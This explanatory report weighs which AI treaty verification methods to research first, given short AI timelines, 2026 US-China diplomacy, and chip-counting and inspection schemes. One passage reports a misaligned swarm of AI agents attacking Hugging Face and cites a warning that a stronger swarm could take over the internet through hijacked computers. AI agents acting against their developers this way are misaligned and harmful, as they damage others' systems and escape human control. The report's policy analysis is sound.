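# How short AI timelines affect which AI verification methods to research first

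## What is AI verification, and what is being chosen between?

AI verification means checking that a party to an agreement on artificial intelligence does what it promised, even if it would rather cheat. Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Developers train a model by running vast quantities of data through specialised processors (AI chips) in data centres. The computation this takes is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips perform. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the most powerful models of that year took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Each state wants to know that the other is staying below the limit, because if only one complies, it gives up a lead in a technology that both regard as strategic.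 A government that foresees this risk may not sign.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar treaty. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risks of very advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that sets FLOP thresholds, and members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips.

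An inspector can count missiles, but a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative point out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The state under inspection has good reasons to keep such tools out, because a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), code and data are commercial and sometimes military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats this conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. Ideally, the other side would learn whether any training run crossed the limit and almost nothing else.

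Researchers use "Prover" for the state that must show its compliance and "Verifier" for the state or agency that checks it. In a treaty between two rivals, each government is both Prover and Verifier.

### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from self-reporting. Each party reports which large groups of AI chips its companies own and what those companies have used them for, preferably through technology that protects the secrets involved. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The Verifier then has two tasks: to check that the declared uses are as described and within the rules, and to check that the other side has left nothing out.

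A state could cheat on the treaty above in four ways. It could declare a training run falsely, such as by understating its size. It could accurately declare a forbidden run and hope nobody notices that it breaks the treaty. It could run a secret job on declared chips and claim they were idle or doing something else. Or it could assemble chips in a data centre that the other side does not know about. The first two belong to the half of the task that concerns declared uses, and the last two belong to the other half.

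A state that wants to cheat will sensibly choose the least risky route, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the checks would expose a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. A careful violator would then hide a data centre and be caught about 20% of the time, however good the checks on declarations were. Baker and colleagues add that a state might also spread violations over several routes, keeping each too small to notice. This affects research priorities because a perfect record of what the declared chips did is worth little if the other side can hide a large number of chips, and a complete map of its data centres doesn't show what runs in them.

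Verification also leaves two related problems unsolved. The first is enforcement, or deciding what to do about a violation. Baker and colleagues draw a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear commitments and mostly refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. The second is choosing a good rule. Two governments might convince each other that every model stayed below the FLOP limit, but one of those models might still be dangerous.

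### The methods

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which sorts the verification measures in eight proposed agreements, counts up to a hundred in a single source. Most of the methods researchers discuss fall into a few families.

A declaration is a party's own report of its chips, data centres, training runs or models. It takes little effort to produce, and most other methods involve comparing a declaration with something else. A declaration alone proves very little. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification.

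National technical means are intelligence tools, such as satellites and signals interception, that a state can use without the other side's help. A large data centre gives off heat that an infrared camera can detect, and customs records may show where chips have gone. Wasil and colleagues also list countermeasures, such as building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

Inspections and staff interviews need the other side's consent. Inspectors visit sites to count chips and look for signs of tampering. Interviews, like programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, rely on how hard it is to keep a large workforce silent about a violation.

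Confidential computing is a set of chip features that run code in a protected area which the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. With both, a Verifier could in principle run an agreed test on a secret model without seeing the model. NVIDIA's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips already have these features.

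Re-execution means repeating sampled parts of a declared computation, on chips that the Verifier trusts, to see whether the results match. A zero-knowledge proof aims at similar assurance through mathematics. It shows that a machine carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the wider family of privacy-preserving techniques as ways for one party to run a program on its private data while the other sees only the result, yet can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. Interest in these techniques extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.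 Doing this for an entire training run is a much larger task.

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing between AI chips so that a Verifier can check it against the declared work. Tamper-proof hardware means chips or enclosures that resist, reveal or respond to physical interference. In the most ambitious designs, this hardware would also enforce the rules by blocking any work that breaks them.

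Wasil and colleagues group verification methods by whose cooperation they need, and Baker and colleagues group them by where the evidence comes from (the AI chip, a device attached to it, or people). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It describes the three as complementary and notes that the mechanisms "vary in maturity". A funder cannot tell from any of these groupings how soon a given method could be used in a treaty.

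### Four stages of readiness

"Ready" is ambiguous here because people use it to mean at least four things. A method may work in a laboratory. It may have withstood red teams, expert testers who try to defeat it as a hostile state would. It may be installed on enough of the world's AI chips to matter. Or governments may trust it enough to stake national security on its results.

Baker and colleagues recommend a sequence for the technical part: development and pilots, then red teaming by the best available attackers, then manufacture and adoption. This order keeps testers and chipmakers, whose time is limited, from working on designs that are not worth it. Confidential computing did not follow this order. It is already on sale in large numbers of chips and was widely installed before it had passed expert red teaming, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the present versions.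 They call whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but in the same table they call the programmes' effectiveness unclear.

Network taps are near the beginning of the path. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds this equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. It also describes a testbed at a start-up, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This testbed is part of the expert-attack stage, and even after a good result the equipment would still have to be installed. Baker and colleagues think that precise checks might need one sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of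 devices.

Maturity ratings can hide these differences. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) labels a mechanism "novel" if export authorities do not yet use it but could build it from existing frameworks or technology. One example is a location check that times how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers. The label is reasonable for an export office, but a treaty negotiator also needs to know whether the check has withstood a determined state and whether a rival government would accept the result. The paper suggests using export controls to try out tools that broader agreements might use later, which would at least produce some evidence on both points.

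Keeping the stages apart also helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements today, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that no AI verification technology is mature and that most of the promising ones are not yet working prototypes. The agreements that Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today are mainly familiar ones, such as pooling resources for a shared goal. They judge that rules on what data centres compute, such as a FLOP limit, cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a similar gap when it classifies 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility. Those that score well are mostly useful for monitoring or administrative enforcement, while those a treaty would need most, including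 on-chip meters and proof of training, are still in research and development.

### The two positions

Very few people are available to close that gap. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that optimistic. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a September 2026 essay, counts fewer than 100 people working full-time on monitoring and verifying leading AI systems. What they should work on depends partly on when a governance window opens, meaning a period when leaders are willing to conclude an agreement on AI. Nobody knows when that will happen. The choice is between near-ready methods, which states could use within about a year with existing technology and institutions, and long-horizon methods, which need years of research, testing or manufacturing before states could rely on them.

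People who would research near-ready methods first expect the decision to come in a crisis. The September essay compares it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. In a crisis, leaders would have to work with "the verification you have", meaning spies, satellites, inspectors and export data. In this view, researchers should therefore concentrate on what officials could deploy and trust at that moment: inspection protocols, thermal and satellite monitoring, accounts of where chips have gone, and attestation. These would support an interim deal, a quick and limited agreement meant to allow time to negotiate a better one. Most of the slower work could wait until that deal had brought in more money and staff.

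The case for continuing to invest in long-horizon methods starts with how long they take to develop. The five years that Harack and colleagues estimate begin only when serious effort does. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until research has made substantial progress. IFP worries that if nobody can verify a narrow limit on the most dangerous work, a policy of slowing AI selectively may turn into a general halt. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles during the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. On this view, a durable deal, with verification strong enough for rivals to rely on for years, requires tools that governments cannot improvise once talks begin.

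Some proposals draw on both. IFP wants hardware testbeds and a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start now, and it also asks intelligence agencies to prepare for a deal that comes before the new technology is ready. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya at MIRI, sketches equipment that technicians could fit to existing data centres, for use between states that do not trust each other. Such a design needs new devices but would not have to wait for a new generation of AI chips.

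## How soon might an agreement be needed?

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. People who expect short timelines, meaning before about 2030, often conflate four different dates when they conclude that verification must be ready by then too.

The danger date is when AI becomes dangerous enough to need limits. The willingness date is when leaders become ready to agree on limits, which opens a governance window. The signing date is when they conclude a deal, and the verification date is when the deal's checks must work. Researchers have until the verification date to get those checks ready, but an AI timeline is at best an estimate of the danger date.

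The dates could come in a different order. An accident with a fairly weak system could frighten leaders into a deal years before the danger date. A government might refuse to sign until it had seen the checks work, which would put the verification date before the signing date. Or the parties might phase in their obligations, leaving a year or two after signing to install equipment.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous in mid-2028. In one scenario, an accident in early 2027 alarms both governments, they sign a deal that summer, and the checks must work by autumn. In another, AI develops at the same speed, but leaders argue about the evidence until 2030, negotiate for two years, and need working checks in 2033. A method that takes five years to develop, starting in January 2027, would arrive more than four years too late in the first scenario and a year early in the second. In a third, leaders never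 agree and no method is used.

The willingness date may be late partly because politics is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compares the meeting of AI and political institutions to a scene from *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree who takes a full day to say hello, to defend his forest.

### What forecasters expect

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also said it had already built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI knows more than outsiders about how its systems perform, but its target partly reflects ambition, and it didn't say how likely it was to meet it.

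The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress from trends in what AI systems can do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) looks at the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, a six- to eightfold increase each year. If the trend held, a year after AI could complete a day's work, it could complete more than a week's work. The trend might not hold, and success on self-contained test tasks may not carry over to messier work.

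The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, produce much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has itself warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

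In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first date is for a single system that can pass a set of tests, including an exam and a video game. The second is for a system that can also pass harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot, an ability that has little to do with whether AI needs an international agreement.

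These dates are more than twenty years apart partly because they refer to different events. An AI system could do most AI research long before it outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant. Many people who want limits worry most about AI doing AI research, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. So someone could accept the panel's median of 2050 for AGI and still expect AI to become dangerous before 2030.

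In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He wrote this in September, which means about March to September 2027. He gives no probability, and he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. But his warning is more useful for estimating the danger date than a forecast of when AI will pass an exam, because he describes a specific harm.

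### How willing were leaders in 2026?

People at AI companies acted first. On 28 July, employees published a letter asking for tools to pace AI development. Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps need not strictly follow that order. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making their models safer.

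Amodei went further on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones, and to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to *'Beyond our control'* in The Business Times. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that improves its successors, according to *Is AI development outpacing human control?* in Business Standard. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

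These delays last weeks, and the companies can end them when they like. They are stronger evidence of worry among the people closest to the technology than of an imminent agreement between governments. Congress may now be more likely to pass safety legislation, according to The Business Times, because of sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections. However, an American law would not bind China. Amodei also backs three bills that would tighten export restrictions on technology such as AI chips, and Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up.

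The US and Chinese governments discussed an official AI dialogue in May, when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, and held the first round in September. Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that this round took place within their regular trade consultations. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". This is mostly a difference in vocabulary, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

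An incident channel is a much smaller step than a limit on training. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times, in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to the same article. Even this step needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September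 results may already be close to the most that the present relationship allows.

There has been little follow-up so far. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The next round was confirmed for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). No reports are available of what that round produced, if it went ahead as planned.

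Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In terms of the four dates, the leaders have announced an understanding but have not set a verification date.

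Trump's statements are mixed evidence on whether there will be a governance window during his presidency. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He has since declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though at the Shenzhen summit he said that "we have to be careful". *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, published in Mint, cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both he and Xi want regulations.

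Prominent Chinese experts are also reluctant to slow AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong, they rejected OpenAI and Anthropic's calls to do so, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else, but he accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Neither man speaks for the government, but their comments suggest that Chinese experts might accept narrow rules on particular dangers sooner than a general slowdown. Such rules would need different checks from a limit on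 all large training runs.

### A treaty or a crisis

How much warning researchers get depends on how a deal comes about. If governments began talks on AI in January 2027 and kept to the pace of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they would have a text by the start of 2030 and a treaty in force by the start of 2032. On Harack and colleagues' estimate, a FLOP limit could be verifiable by then if serious effort began when the talks did.

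Checks can also start after a treaty takes effect. The nuclear treaty took effect in March 1970. It gave member states without nuclear weapons 180 days to begin negotiating inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and 18 months from the start of those talks to bring the agreements into force. Long negotiations would also help researchers because diplomats could tell them which rules they were considering. However, AI may become dangerous before a treaty starts working, as would happen if the danger date is in 2028 and the treaty starts working in 2032.

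The Cuban Missile Crisis began with almost no warning. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove them. Fidel Castro then refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so the United States checked the withdrawal from the air and at sea, where Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on deck so that Americans could count them. Nobody had designed this procedure in advance, but it worked because missiles are large and the Soviet Union was willing to show them.

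A computation can't be shown to inspectors the way a ship's crew can uncover cargo on deck. An emergency deal on AI would therefore probably have to restrict something easier to see, such as whether a known data centre is running. If leaders make a deal in response to a crisis, preparation time ends on the day the crisis begins, unless an interim deal extends it. The crisis could begin next month or in ten years.

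The test ban of 1963 had features of both pictures. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since the 1950s, and the talks had stalled partly over how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil. Nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on a text in under two weeks. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments. It left out underground tests, for which the United States had wanted inspectors. The verification available at the time determined what the quick deal covered. Similarly, a government that could check only the location of AI chips when an agreement became politically possible might get a deal that covered chips but not training.

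The events of 2026 don't settle which picture is more likely for AI. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and expect to meet again in Miami in December, so they could decide quickly if both wanted to. But their officials are still working out how to tell each other about accidents.

### What a funder can learn from the dates

A research funder can use these dates to rule out methods that would not be ready in time. A method that needs five years of work from January 2027 cannot support a deal whose checks must work before 2032, but one that needs a year could support almost any deal except one reached in the coming months.

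The dates are much less help in deciding which deal to prepare for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder sees a 60% chance of AI becoming dangerous before 2030. The funder thinks leaders have a 25% chance of concluding a deal by then if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a deal before 2030 is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 17%. If new evidence about AI raises the 60% to 80%, the overall chance rises only to 21%. If a change in politics instead doubles the 25% to 50%, it rises to 32%. The forecasts from OpenAI, Metaculus and the others mostly help estimate the 60%. For the 25%, the funder has little evidence except a few summits and speeches that people can interpret in opposite ways.

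The funder's choices may also affect that 25%. Amodei says that coordination with authoritarian governments depends partly on finding a way to verify compliance. A convincing demonstration that the checks work could bring forward the date when governments are willing to make an agreement, so a funder may be able to influence that date as well as predict it.

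## What can be verified now with declarations, intelligence and inspectors?

If leaders agreed on limits to AI in the next few months, the checks would have to rely on records, satellites and people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could still work. Most of the methods they survey need years of research, but they argue that greater access can often replace missing technology. For example, secure chips that proved their location to a distant server would let a government avoid admitting foreign inspectors, but Scher and Thiergart thought such chips were at least two years away. Until they exist, inspectors can visit data centres and count the chips there.

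### Counting the chips

The basic check is an inventory of AI chips. The Verifier adds up the chips that manufacturers have made, then subtracts those that owners have provably destroyed and those that inspectors have found. Any remaining chips are unaccounted for, and someone could be using them to cheat.

Nuclear operators give the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of all the nuclear material at a site by type, quantity and location, and the agency compares the list with what its inspectors find (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Krawec suggests an equivalent list for data centres, but rates it as hard to introduce because no international body has the power to demand one. The United States and China could avoid this problem by exchanging lists directly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry of chip owners and locations would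 take less than a year to set up.

Chip makers' production and sales records are a good place to start because they don't come from the data centre's owner. They would expose a company that bought 50,000 chips and declared 30,000. There are also few manufacturers to ask. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

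Sales records miss chips that change hands later. MIRI's draft agreement estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s (an NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing others) into China. A state could also order its own manufacturers to keep false books. To detect this, a Verifier could inspect the factories and compare their reported output with their purchases of memory and other parts. Baker and colleagues suggest also asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment for their records.

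Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has already tried a rough version of this count using public information. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Many of the other 4.5 million probably belong to smaller companies that a more thorough search could identify, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Governments that could demand sales records should do better. But a Verifier that knows who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities, though it was looking only for large ones.

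The next step is for each state to declare its data centres and let inspectors visit. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on a site's list instead of every one. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, checking 60 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Cameras could then show whether anyone removed chips between visits. Baker and colleagues also propose checking each building's design for hidden rooms, as the nuclear agency does.

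Inspectors visiting declared sites would catch a state that had moved chips out of one, but they wouldn't find a site that the state had never declared.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, authorities would start monitoring every cluster larger than 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, on the first day. They would reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, and would take about two years to find the rest, down to 16 chips. The largest sites come first because they hold most of the chips and could be used to break the rules soonest. This timetable is untested, and it assumes that governments have spent time locating large clusters and training staff before the agreement takes effect. A deal signed in a crisis might leave no time for that.

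### How much could a cheat do with the missing chips?

No stocktake will be perfect, so negotiators need to know how large a gap they can tolerate. They can estimate it from how long the missing chips would take to complete a forbidden training run:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice.

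Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,000,000 AI chips and inspectors can't account for 2% of them. If each of the 20,000 missing chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that, together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. That is between two and three times the computation Meta used in 2024 to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model.

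So a count that is 98% accurate would still allow the run, but it would give the other side nearly five months to discover it. If the count missed 10% of the chips, those 100,000 chips could finish the run in 29 days. The time also depends on the size of the total stock. Missing 2% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted would leave out about 400,000, which could finish the run in about a week if one state controlled them all.

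Better algorithms also shorten the time. MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After one year of such progress, the 20,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in 48 days, and after two years in 16. Progress can come in jumps. The same research attributes a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models. To keep the same models out of reach, a treaty would have to keep lowering its FLOP limit, and a lower limit requires a more accurate count.

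MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The 20,000 chips could complete a run of that size in a day and a half, and even 1,000 chips could do it in a month. A stocktake accurate enough for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be far too rough for this one.

### Looking for the missing chips

A Verifier can also search for undeclared sites directly. The 20,000 chips in the example would draw about 26 megawatts (MW), based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. The cooling equipment that removes their heat often distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image.

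Satellites are good at finding data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The paper relies on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software missed only four data centres in its sample, all below 10 MW. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

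However, nobody was trying to hide the data centres in Clymer's test. A state could divide the 20,000 chips among three sites that each drew less than 9 MW, and link them to train one model. Training across several sites is less efficient than using one, but researchers are getting better at it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state actively conceals its work, a Verifier can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

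Electricity records could help inspectors find a data centre disguised as something else. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, so inspectors would have to visit any that looked suspicious. MIRI's draft agreement suggests inspecting every smelter. The host government could withhold or falsify the records, and a site with its own generator might not appear in them. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity.

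A state might also try to hide a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether one could hold 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable. The water would usually disperse the heat before a satellite could detect it, and underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres of the data centre to pick it up, which generally means inside that state's territorial waters.

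Maintenance would be the harder problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Technicians fix many such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable. Under water, a state would have to keep raising the capsules or install a lot of spare equipment. Construction would also be conspicuous, since perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely use a mine or an ordinary industrial building. If so, a Verifier with limited staff should spend more time checking warehouses than searching the seabed.

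Some of this searching can start before any agreement. Krawec recommends a public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments, modelled on one that the nuclear agency updates twice a day. Independent researchers could build it without any government's permission.

The electricians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers who work on a secret data centre may reveal what satellites miss. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would have a 63% chance of exposure, and one with 40 people an 18% chance. In reality, the chances aren't independent. A state would choose loyal people, tell most of them very little and threaten anyone who might talk.

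MIRI's draft agreement rates whistleblowers as very useful for checking on another country, whatever the size of the cluster, and interviews as helpful but too weak to rely on. These ratings are judgements made without trial data, but it makes sense that a willing informant would be more useful than an employee whose government has prepared them for questioning. An informant can also explain what a project is for, which can't be learned from a power bill.

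### Limiting the links between chips

Negotiators can make inspection easier by choosing a rule that inspectors can check by looking. Scher and Thiergart propose one such rule for declared data centres, a limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data.

Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. The groups must share their proposed changes to the model's weights before they continue. A group that only answers users' questions receives and sends text, which is far less data. A slow link between groups would therefore hinder training but have little effect on ordinary use.

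Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, and groups of 128 H100s. To train the model, each group would have to send about 812 gigabytes of changes to the weights every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. Answering questions would require at most about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less.

A cheater could narrow this difference. Experiments suggest that groups can exchange updates a hundred times less often and also compress them by a factor of a hundred, though most of this evidence comes from much smaller models. Training would then need about 13 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would still make the run about a hundred times slower and leave enough bandwidth for text. The links can normally carry 400,000 times that limit.

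Inspectors could check the equipment on visits and watch it through cameras without seeing any code, weights or data, whereas a network tap would copy the traffic. The rule needs switches with a slow setting that inspectors can recognise, which Scher and Thiergart think would take only minor changes to existing equipment. They also suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage, because a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone might be enough for training.

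Loading the Llama model through such a slow link would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. A cheat could use those moments to share updates, but each group would have to complete about 28,000 training steps in between. The experiments they cite tested intervals of up to 500 steps, and in one of them performance had already started to suffer at 500. This loophole therefore looks tolerable for now, though that depends on how quickly techniques for training with infrequent updates improve.

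The rule doesn't stop a single group of chips from training a model. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, 128 chips would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 226 days to perform 10²⁴. Link limits therefore suit a treaty that bans very large runs better than they suit MIRI's stricter one. A state could also switch the links back to full speed if it decided to leave the treaty. That is a serious weakness in a durable deal, but it might make an interim deal easier to accept.

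### Inspecting a whole company

A link limit can't show what a company's researchers are working on. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection", a much more intrusive check that could. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they couldn't change anything.

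Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would require no new technology because the companies already monitor themselves. Most record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and they keep logs of experiments to track their use of computing power. A company would only have to let inspectors read these records, and AI agents could help search them. Inspectors could then enforce fairly detailed rules, such as requiring people to supervise AI systems that do AI research, or allowing post-training (further training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour) only for approved purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their military bases to count warheads, and Choussat and Khoja think that governments could check work logs in the same way if they wanted to. They expect such inspections to support a slowdown of many years, during which researchers could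 develop better methods.

The comparison with warheads is imperfect because inspectors can see for themselves whether a warhead is there, whereas a company writes its own logs and could omit or falsify entries. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of confidence that an audit of an AI company could provide, the highest of which would be enough to rule out any deception that mattered. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

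Brundage and colleagues have private auditors in mind, and government inspectors who could go anywhere and read everything might do better. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, a problem that permanent inspectors would avoid. But a company cheating on a treaty might have its government's help. Inspectors could start with existing tools, as Choussat and Khoja say, though nobody has shown that inspectors using them would catch a state determined to deceive them.

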